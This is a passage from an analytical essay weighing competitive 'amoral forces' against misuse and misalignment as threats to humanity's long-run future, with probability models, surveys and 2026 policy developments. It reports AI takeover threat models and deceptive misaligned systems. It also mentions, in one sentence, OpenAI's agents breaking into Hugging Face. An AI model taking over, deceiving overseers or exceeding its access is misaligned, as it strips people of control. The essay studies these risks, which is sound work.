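or about 11% of the best. If the factors were added and averaged, it would be worth 80%. One serious failure matters even more. In an example from the essay, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

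MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a future whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its expected value is about 0.03, and three quarters of such futures are worth less than 0.034. Only about one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

They support the model with examples of mistakes people could make without noticing. People might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. They might fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also matter, or with rich human lives when only bliss matters. A competitive world would settle many of these questions according to what was profitable, and its inhabitants might be satisfied with the answers.

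The expected value of 0.03 depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A wise and well-governed society might do well on all of them for the same reasons. If all five always took the same value, the expected value would rise to about 0.17. The factors also may not multiply. Someone with severe chronic pain but a loving family and satisfying work has lost a great deal, but many people would say that the good parts of that life still count for nearly as much as they did before the pain.

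A more basic objection is that factors can be negative. A civilisation that treated its digital workers so badly that their lives were worse than not existing would do more harm the larger it grew. If nine factors stood at 0.9 and the tenth at −0.5, the product would be about −0.19. Negative factors also make the multiplication hard to take literally, since two of them would produce a positive future. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they do not think such futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

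In the same discussion he warns that "close to zero" does not mean "empty". A common-sense utopia might achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible, yet its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good in history so far. This is awkward for the definition of existential catastrophe, because if the best futures are good enough, a world that almost everyone alive today would be delighted to reach could count as a drastic loss.

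### The view that most pleasant futures are good enough

Some people will reject the scale because of that result. On what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an easygoing view, a wide range of happy futures is almost as good as the best. For example, value might level off as good things accumulate. If one solar system of flourishing people already provided 80% of all possible value, billions more galaxies could add only the other 20%. Competition could then waste most of the universe with little loss of value, as long as it left one such solar system alone.

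Alternatively, value may keep rising in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best future. This view also has the strange implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia limited to the solar system.

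MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this seems wrong, but they find that most ways of making value level off do not help:

- If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value still rises almost in proportion to resources.
- If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things count separately, tiny amounts of harm become decisive. One star system's worth of misery among 10²² happy ones could be enough to cancel most of the value.
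- If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view really is easygoing. But when vast amounts of good and bad exactly balance, adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that an easygoing view is unlikely to be right. The argument is less decisive than this suggests, because each side has to accept something hard to believe. A person may be more confident that a common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal than that any of the mathematical objections to easygoing views is fatal. The paper's method also leaves out moral views on which some futures cannot be compared. For anyone who holds such a view, or an easygoing one, the main dangers of competition are misery, extinction and the disappearance of conscious life, and falling short of the best possible future matters much less.

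### Why a great future is unlikely to be a by-product

If the best futures are a narrow target, reaching one without aiming at it would be a remarkable coincidence unless something pushed the world in that direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the possibility that something could. Wings evolved more than once through natural selection without anyone designing them, and the modern world became rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich all of humanity. Adam Smith's butcher and baker provide dinner because they want to earn a living.

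They doubt that self-interest would work as well for value in general. Trade helps people who can take part in it, but merely possible people cannot pay anyone to create them, and digital servants may be in no position to refuse their work. Some of the best possible experiences may also require minds so different from present ones that nobody alive could have those experiences, in which case nobody would pursue them for selfish reasons.

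Wings evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Competition could produce a great future in a similar way only if whatever made the future great also helped competitors at each step. Good health might meet this condition for as long as workers are human, because healthy people work better. The most valuable use of a galaxy is much less likely to also be the one that produces the most growth.

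MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a few uses of a galaxy are far better than the rest. If so, a competitor that chose its activities for their usefulness would almost always miss the best ones. This would matter less if many uses were about equally good. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such ratings are weak evidence, because intensity is not the same as value and people may have no reliable way to measure either.

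MacAskill and Moorhouse list a future that nobody chose (citing Assadi) among the "blockers" that could keep humanity from a great outcome even if nearly everyone came to share the right values and wanted to act on them.

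## What could stop competition from deciding the future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people choose their future. A world government could ban practices that help competitors but that almost nobody wants. Without one, states or other powerful actors might agree to avoid such practices and hold one another to the agreement, which Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. And if defence is much easier than attack, which he calls strong defensive advantage, a community could live as it likes without losing its territory to more competitive neighbours.

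Each condition makes a chosen future possible but does not guarantee one. For example, a world government might ignore the problem or collapse before addressing it.

### The chance that all three are missing

Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions were absent. He therefore multiplies the probabilities of each absence to get a lower bound:

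P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government will form. If none does, they put the chance of no strong coordination at 60%, and if both are missing, the chance of no strong defensive advantage at 50%. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. These figures are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

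For the result to fall below 1%, the three probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 0.21, because the formula multiplies them. Someone could reach this by giving every step a fairly low probability or one step a very low probability.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | All three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 21% |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.9% |
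| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.8% |

The failures may share a cause, so being fairly confident at every step is harder than it looks. If states never form a world government because they cannot trust each other, they will probably struggle to keep treaties too. Raising the chance of no coordination in the middle row from 21% to 50% for this reason would increase the total to 2.2%.

The product is a lower bound only if competition is sure to win when all three conditions are missing. It might not be, since agents with good values might keep up with their rivals, or competition might happen to favour what people would have chosen anyway. If there were a 10% chance of either happening, the 21% would fall to 18.9%. But the true probability could also be higher than the product, because a condition might not last. For example, a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for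 only a tiny part of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Assadi multiplies the result by one minus the probability that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI before an evolutionary future begins. A 20% chance of such a disaster would reduce 18.9% to about 15%. This correction suits extinction better than AI takeover, because several AI systems might keep competing with each other after taking over.

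### How a world government might form

Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within its territory. A world government would hold that monopoly everywhere, including any settlements in space. Assadi sees the long trend towards larger units, from single cells to animals and from bands of foragers to superpowers, as some evidence that a world government will form. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, so history can also support the forecast that none will.

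Such a government could grow out of existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons. It cannot use force against them, and Assadi would call global institutions a world government only once they could enforce their decisions directly. A world government could also come from somewhere unexpected. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa might have considered only the Persian and Byzantine empires, and so missed the rise of Islam.

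A country might instead conquer the rest after its economy outgrew theirs. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15% to, say, 95%. That would require the country's output to grow more than 100-fold relative to everyone else's. Britain's grew about 17-fold, which would take a country from 15% to about 76%.

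Wealth alone may not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. But if one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others without a large economic lead.

### Why rational rivals fail to agree

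A war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement on similar terms would have. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational leaders may not reach such a settlement.

One obstacle is private information. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain 50 from fighting and the weaker state expects 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 85%, it expects 75 from war. Its rival, still believing the chance is 60%, will offer no more than 70.

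Revealing the weapon could make a deal possible, but it could also help the rival prepare a defense. Similarly, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because the proof could make them easier to destroy. A leader's willingness to fight is even harder to prove, because lie detectors are unreliable.

The other obstacle is the difficulty of committing to an agreement. If the stronger state accepts 60% of the territory, the extra resources may make it stronger still, and it can then try to take the rest. No court can compel a powerful state to keep a treaty the way courts enforce contracts between companies.

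Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining a climate treaty pay a large deposit, which they would lose by breaking it. The same idea could work for the two firms developing a risky technology in the earlier example, where each earned 1 more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival did. If a firm lost a deposit of 1.5 by being fast, it would always do better by being careful. The scheme needs a trustworthy party to hold the money and a reliable way to detect cheating.

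New technology might help with both. Cryptographers can already make zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that states might use them to share only the facts that a negotiation requires. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement without further orders.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows how such a project could go wrong. It asked programmers to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but let a country cheat. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

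### Agreements that have worked

People sometimes solve collective action problems without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were worried about overfishing and agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that boats would not interfere with each other, and drew lots for starting places. Each day everyone moved along by one spot, so each boat had a turn at every spot over the year. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. The rotation probably made this easier, because anyone who stayed in a good spot would be taking the place of another fisher, who had every reason to complain.

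Assadi's international example is the campaign to limit CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. It succeeded even though no world government could force countries to comply. But manufacturers could make refrigerators and spray cans with other substances, so countries could give up CFCs and keep the products. A country that stopped developing advanced AI might expect to lose far more, particularly if it thought the leading country could dominate everyone else. The ozone agreement is good evidence that sovereign states can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they will when military power is at stake.

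Agreement would also be easier if people came to want similar things. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so people in a much wealthier world might have less reason to risk a fight over resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the *Better Futures* series, argues on similar grounds that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This argument would not persuade an agent that always wanted more. Assadi also considers whether better evidence or further moral reflection might bring people's values together, but leaves the question open.

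### Whether AI systems could make binding agreements

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate far better than people do. Such a system might alter itself so that it had to keep a promise, then show its code to prove the change. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably "behave as a single agent". Assadi accepts that anyone confident of this could reasonably consider an evolutionary future very unlikely.

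Assadi himself is not convinced. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be as hard for them to read and change as human brains are for people. They might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, since trustworthy partners get better deals. But they would also gain from deceiving one another, and he thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

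Even perfect bargaining would not resolve every conflict, because a locust-like agent would have no reason to agree to stop growing. Whether people benefited would also depend on whose interests the AI systems represented in the bargaining.

### Safety behind strong defences

A community that nobody can invade does not need an agreement with its rivals. Assadi suggests the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. Farmers could not displace them while ocean navigation was too primitive to bring many settlers. The islanders lost this advantage when ships improved, although some still live by hunting and gathering.

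Future groups might compete as hard as their rivals until defence became easy, and only then start living by their own values. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect one another. Before then, the outcome depends partly on the uncertain physics of war in space, and partly on whether people are willing to give up things they value now for the sake of a very distant future.

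### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom reaches a stronger conclusion than Assadi. He argues that if selection would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and do worthwhile things for their own sake, only a singleton could save them. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code that ensures its own enforcement.

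Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents: stopping their competitors from appearing, and changing which agents do best. He rejects relying on the first because some people alive today would already choose to copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. That leaves the second, which means changing the rewards. A singleton could ban outsourcing, in which minds hand over their abilities to more efficient specialists, but a ban would sacrifice everything that outsourcing produces. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

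Suppose the wealth of outsourcing minds grows by 3% a year and that of eudaemonic minds by 2%, and the outsourcers start with a tenth of all wealth. A yearly tax of 0.9% on the outsourcers' wealth would pay for a subsidy of 0.1% on everyone else's. Both groups would then grow at 2.1%, and neither would displace the other. Society would keep the benefits of outsourcing, and the tax would discourage it except where it was most useful.

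One country could not safely do this alone. If a neighbour with no such tax grew at 3%, its wealth relative to the taxing country's would grow about 80-fold over 500 years. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and the country that protected worthwhile lives would shrink in importance, fall to its rival or drop the policy. A singleton would escape this pressure because it has no rival.

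Bostrom argues that voluntary contributions may not be able to replace a tax, because the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good. A million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference. If they all spent the money on something else, the minds would disappear, though the people would all have preferred to contribute to a common fund.

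Bostrom's conclusion holds only if a more productive rival could eventually overwhelm a less productive one. If defence were strong enough, the taxing country could let its neighbour grow 80 times richer and still keep its own way of life, though it would lose its share of unclaimed resources. Assadi's scheme allows for this, so Bostrom's "only" is too strong unless defence is weak or unclaimed space matters a great deal.

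Keeping a singleton together across the galaxy would be difficult. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey its laws, one of which would require them to pass the desire on to their descendants. The checks that they had done so would have to improve over time. With a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of failure in each generation, a line of descendants would almost certainly have broken away after 10,000 generations. If the chance halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. The singleton could also delay settling space until it had developed reliable checks.

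### Locking in values with AI

A government that wanted to control the distant future would need its aims to last. Written constitutions preserve aims poorly, because words never capture everything their authors meant and later generations often disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explored in 2022 how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change this. Assadi, drawing on them, describes a civilisation in which AGI does most of the work, makes the most important decisions and enforces the laws. If people could preserve the goals of these systems exactly, the civilisation's values might stay fixed indefinitely.

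This is called lock-in, and Assadi would count it as humanity choosing its future if some group of people, even a small one, had decided what the goals should be. A dictator's goals would last as well as a democracy's, so lock-in could solve the problem of competition while leaving almost everyone without a choice.

Competition may also always influence which values survive. To preserve its values, an agent has to check that each successor shares them, which is hardest when the successor has an entirely new design. An agent that is content for any successor to hold power can adopt new designs sooner and spread more freely. Selection would then favour agents that are somewhat careless about preserving their values, but not completely careless, because an agent whose successors had nothing in common with it would have no lasting influence. Even a singleton might face competition between its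 own departments or AI systems.

Competitive pressure would be strongest while there were new technologies to discover and new places to settle. If both ran out, being careful would be less of a disadvantage. A singleton, meaning a single secure power, could also forbid risky designs, so the argument applies less to a world with a singleton than to one with many competing powers.

If competition continued, people would have little hope of determining the future exactly as they wanted, but they could still influence it. Living things still carry features inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since then. Continued competition would also make it harder for any agent with a single fanatical goal to control everything forever.

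### What a single power could do wrong

The economist Bryan Caplan considers world government more dangerous than many of the problems it might solve. On Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The estimate already allows for the chance that no such government will ever form. If a world government had a 25% chance of forming and were the only route to lasting totalitarian rule, the risk once it formed would be 20%.

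Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian states. A regime lasts only if the next generation of leaders believes in it. But while freer countries exist, future leaders have to learn from them to avoid falling behind, and in doing so may come to doubt their own system. Under a world state, there would be no freer countries to compare it with. As Assadi quotes him, such a state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and avoiding all change would make it more stable.

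The technologies that could help humanity choose its future might therefore also help a tyrant keep control of it. Assadi suggests that ending death from old age would let leaders stay in power and prevent the change in values that comes with each generation. AGI could enforce a ruler's wishes without a successor. Caplan warns against anything that solves the problem of succession, and these two technologies would solve it more thoroughly than anything available to past dictators.

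*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, gives a reason to think the risk is smaller. A regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first to dominate much of the world and then to protect itself against outside rivals and internal threats. But a world government formed to control competition would already have completed part of the first step.

A world government could cause harm even if it were not totalitarian. The *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, points out that people can now leave a badly governed country but could not leave a world state. It also argues that voters already know too little about their national governments and would know even less about a global one.

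Hanson worries more about decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks whether global institutions are more like open competition, which keeps producing new things, or like single firms, empires and software systems, which tend to deteriorate. He mentions nuclear power, where strict regulation raised costs and held the industry back. His *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that weak government may have helped cultures adapt by leaving room for competition. A more capable government could let a badly adapted culture become more dysfunctional, though one with better aims could also reverse the decline.

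Caplan thinks stagnation could make a tyrannical world state last longer, while decay of the kind Hanson describes could eventually bring one down. Past empires that collapsed usually had neighbours to invade them or take their trade, so they provide little evidence about a state with no outside rivals. If decay did destroy a world government, competition would begin again, and the government would only have delayed an evolutionary future.

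### Facing both dangers at once

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from taking over. He also finds such control frightening. It might mean banning the creation of minds with certain values, or limiting reproduction, technology and the settlement of space. He compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

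People who fear competition tend to compare it with the wise and gentle control they hope for. Carlsmith objects that they may get something worse, such as a tyranny or a complacent monopoly that prevents anyone from experimenting. People who fear control can make the opposite mistake of assuming that competition will keep producing good results. Fear of either one makes the other look attractive, so he wants people to consider the two dangers together.

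Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a well-chosen future is worth 0.10 of the best possible one and a competitive future is worth 0.04. If a failed attempt to control competition leads to a worthless future, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. If failure leads to a tyranny worth −0.05, the required chance rises to 60%. The required chance is much lower if a competitive future would be nearly worthless.

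Limited measures may avoid some of this risk. Forethought recommends that important new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Countries founded Intelsat, an international satellite network, under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates would give people a chance to correct mistakes, although a government powerful enough to control all competition might be able to ignore the dates.

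### Attempts to slow the AI race in 2026

An agreement reduces the incentive to race if it makes going fast less profitable, as the deposit does, or makes cheating easier to detect and punish. Forethought is fairly hopeful about the United States and China on this second point. Each would probably notice if the other accelerated, and political leaders in both have reason to dislike an economy that doubles every six months. But if AI research were moving fast enough, a country might hope to get ahead before its rival found out.

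*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by Dario Amodei of Anthropic in September 2026, called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could reduce the problem of private information if rivals learned what they found, but they do not make speed less profitable. Coordination on pace would, but it had only been proposed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Any company that slowed down would therefore have had to expect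 at least one large competitor to continue.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Auditors might discourage the most careless behaviour. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that broke it would risk mainly its reputation. It barely changes the incentive to race. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, which could do more because they would impose the same costs on every American developer.

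The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. Trump said around the same time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Regular meetings could help slow the race mainly by leading to shared methods of checking compliance, which both sides would need before they could safely agree to a limit.

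On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026) in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The appointment would affect the incentive to race only if his office gained the power to inspect and penalise companies. Even then, it would have no authority over developers in China.

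## Weighing this threat against misuse and misalignment

Some of the measures that companies and governments took in 2026 could reduce several dangers at once. An auditor inside an AI company might notice a dangerous system, an executive's plan to misuse it, or a safety test that engineers skipped because a rival was ahead. But money and political attention are limited, and somebody has to divide them among amoral forces, misuse and misalignment. None of these threats has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so the comparison depends heavily on judgement, and modest changes in the assumptions can reverse its conclusion.

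### Speed, visibility and what would be lost

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions add up until they cross a critical threshold. An AI takeover or the release of an engineered virus would be decisive, while the harm from amoral forces usually accumulates. But an arms race can end in a sudden war, and the misaligned systems in Christiano's story about easily measured goals do their damage over many years.

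Sudden harm is easier to recognise than gradual harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company knew that something had gone wrong and later paused part of its training. Automating an insurance industry would involve no comparable incident, because each step would look like ordinary business and would please many customers. A slow change gives people more time to respond, but it may never be obvious that they need to.

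Human extinction would be irreversible, and an AI system that had taken over would presumably try to stay in control. An evolutionary future is less clearly permanent. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi suggested that its inhabitants might come to like it and so not want to change it. He also noted that the biggest social and moral changes in history came with new ways of producing things, such as farming and industry. If only a few more of these are possible, society could get stuck after the last one. But these arguments apply mainly to the late stages. Earlier on, many people would still dislike the direction of events, and an agreement between them might change it.

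How much value each threat would destroy is also uncertain. MacAskill points out that a misaligned AI would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so the loss depends on how much worse that civilisation would be than a human one. He and Philip Trammell also think that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually, and that if nobody from Earth settled this part of the universe, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would. If these civilisations were as good as a human one, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

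Misuse could be less bad than extinction or considerably worse. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. Assadi guessed in the Hear This Idea interview that an evolutionary future would be "probably better than nothing". He would be more hopeful if the history of life on Earth, which evolution largely shaped, had contained more happiness than suffering. He would also be more hopeful if wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, because evolution tends to give creatures desires they can sometimes satisfy.

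| | Misuse | Misalignment | Amoral forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood depends on | Who can obtain dangerous tools | How hard alignment is | Whether anything restrains competition |
| Value lost | Some to all, or worse than all under a cruel ruler | Nearly all, unless the AI values something worthwhile | A little to nearly all |
| Speed | Usually sudden | Sudden in a takeover, otherwise gradual | Usually slow, but fast among minds that can copy themselves |
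| Visibility | High once the harm begins | Low while a system deceives people, then high | Low, because early gains are real |
| Reversibility | None after extinction, perhaps some under a dictator | Very little after a takeover | Good at first, then worse as values change |
| People working on it | Many, in government and industry | A growing research field | Few on the long-run problem, many on arms control and competition law |
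| Who can reduce it | Often a single company or country | Often a single company or laboratory | Mostly groups of rivals acting together |

### What researchers have estimated

Many estimates of existential risk barely account for amoral forces. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. A researcher who expected people to survive in a world nobody wanted had no reason to give a higher answer. Assadi notes that Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* also focuses on extinction and discusses undesired dystopias only briefly.

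Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closer to separating the threats. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked each researcher to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

| Scenario | What happens | Closest threat |
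|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking AI | Several AI systems learn by accident to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Misalignment |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue these instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Misalignment, perhaps with competition |
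| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI | Amoral forces or misuse |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war | Misuse |

The median answers for these five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. None of the five describes AI that works as intended while competition gradually removes what people value. A respondent who feared this most would have had to choose "other" or read the scenario about easily measured goals broadly, so the survey provides no separate figure for value erosion.

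The researchers also disagreed a great deal, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median self-reported confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In an online discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors said that readers should treat the results only as "signposts", and that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

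Each answer is a share of the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and the question did not cover the size of that total. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and gave misuse a 12% share, their overall probability for misuse would be 2.4%. The researchers also answered more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their views may have changed considerably since.

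In 2023, Paul Christiano published estimates that distinguish AI takeover from other lasting failures, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how they fit together. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from systems that people build and 7% from later systems that those systems build. He put the chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within those ten years.

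If every takeover counts as irreversible damage and happens within the ten years, 24 percentage points remain for other failures. Subtracting the 9 points for mass death from other causes leaves 15 for futures in which most people survive and no AI takes over, but something still goes permanently wrong. Competition, a dictator or a foolish collective decision might cause some of these, but Christiano did not divide the figure further. He warned readers not to rely on any of these numbers, and said that on different days he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66%.

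In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi put his own probabilities into his lower-bound formula and got a probability of about one tenth for an evolutionary future. The interviewer had expected a higher number, since one could see such a future as the default. Assadi replied that anyone with this view probably expected a world government or agreement to fail at its task even if it existed. He found that plausible but did not know how to evaluate it.

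Assadi puts the probability of an evolutionary future at one tenth or more, while Christiano's best guess for takeover is 22%. Assadi's figure is not a probability of catastrophe, because an evolutionary future can be a good one.

### An example with invented figures

To decide where to work, people also need to know how much of each risk they can remove. The expected value that an effort would save is

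value saved = probability of the loss × share of value lost × share of the risk removed

The figures below are invented. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and value erosion has a 30% chance if there is no takeover, which makes 27% overall. A future that escapes both dangers has a value of 1.

| Threat | Probability | Share of value lost | Share of risk removed | Value saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
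| AI takeover | 10% | 95% | 10% | 0.0095 |
| Value erosion | 27% | 50% | 1% | 0.00135 |

In this example, value erosion has a larger expected loss than takeover (0.135 against 0.095), but effort spent on preventing takeover reduces expected loss about seven times as much as the same effort spent on value erosion. Work on value erosion would be the better choice if that effort could remove more than about 7% of its risk, because 0.135 × 0.07 is about 0.0095, the reduction from work on takeover.

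The threshold depends on how bad a competitive future would be. If such a future lost only 5% of the available value, people would have to remove about 70% of the risk before this work became the better choice. If it lost 95%, removing about 4% would be enough. People who disagree about consciousness in digital minds, or about whether a merely pleasant future is good enough, will therefore set very different thresholds even if they agree about everything else.

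The example also slightly exaggerates the benefit of preventing a takeover, because a world that escapes takeover still faces value erosion. Such a world has a 30% chance of losing half its value, so it is worth 0.85 on average. Lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to 9% therefore adds 0.01 × (0.85 − 0.05), or 0.008, to expected value, and the threshold falls from 7% to about 6%.

Misuse could rank above or below value erosion. If misuse had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other figures were the same as for takeover, the effort would save 0.0038. That is nearly three times the figure for value erosion, even though misuse is by far the less likely of the two in the example.

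### How much effort could achieve

Assadi defines the tractability of value erosion as the difference between the level of risk if nobody tries to prevent it and the level if people make the best effort that they reasonably can:

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given that effort)

In the invented example, effort lowers the risk from 27% to 26.73%, so tractability is 0.27 percentage points, compared with one percentage point for takeover.

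Assadi expects value erosion to be less tractable than more acute risks. People have most reason to fear it if they believe that competition shapes history and that leaders' decisions matter little. But if that belief is true, their own efforts to prevent it will probably matter little too.

Ignoring this connection can greatly inflate the estimated benefit of effort. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that competition decides nearly everything. If it does, value erosion has a 50% probability, and effort removes only 0.2% of that risk. If it doesn't, leaders have a good deal of control, value erosion has a 5% probability, and effort removes 10% of the risk. The average probability is 27.5%, and effort lowers it by 0.3 percentage points, or about 1% of the risk. If the same person instead applied the average removal rate of 5.1% to the average probability, they would expect a reduction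 of 1.4 points, nearly five times the correct figure.

The connection is weaker if competition is powerful today but new technology could restrain it. Assadi himself observes that for most of history nobody had the technology for a world government that could solve global problems, so past failures to choose the future may be weak evidence of what people can do now. Someone could then believe both that value erosion is the default and that a well-timed effort could prevent it.

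Even so, few people can do much about competition by themselves. MacAskill and Trammell note that one foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, and one company can pay for alignment research. But they think many ways of improving the long-run future require regulation, often international, and so depend on persuading others. This difficulty is especially serious for competition, since a country that restrains itself may fall behind.

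They also give reasons not to be too pessimistic. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves a further 1% of a problem. Solving 10% would then take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. They use such calculations to argue that problems that seem at all tractable rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. They also recall that work on AI takeover looked nearly hopeless a decade ago, and that researchers made it more tractable by studying the problem and founding organisations. This example is encouraging but selected, because people tend to remember the unpromising fields that later succeeded.

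### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill compares two ways to improve the long-run future. One is to increase the probability of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, which he calls Surviving, or S. The other is to increase the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, which he calls Flourishing, or F. The expected value of the future is then roughly

S × F

Suppose that the chance of survival (S) is 80% and that the value of the future given survival (F) is 10% of the best feasible future's, which is close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best future. Guaranteeing the best future given survival would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing every threat to survival. If S were 95% and F were 5%, guaranteeing the best future given survival would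 add 361 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

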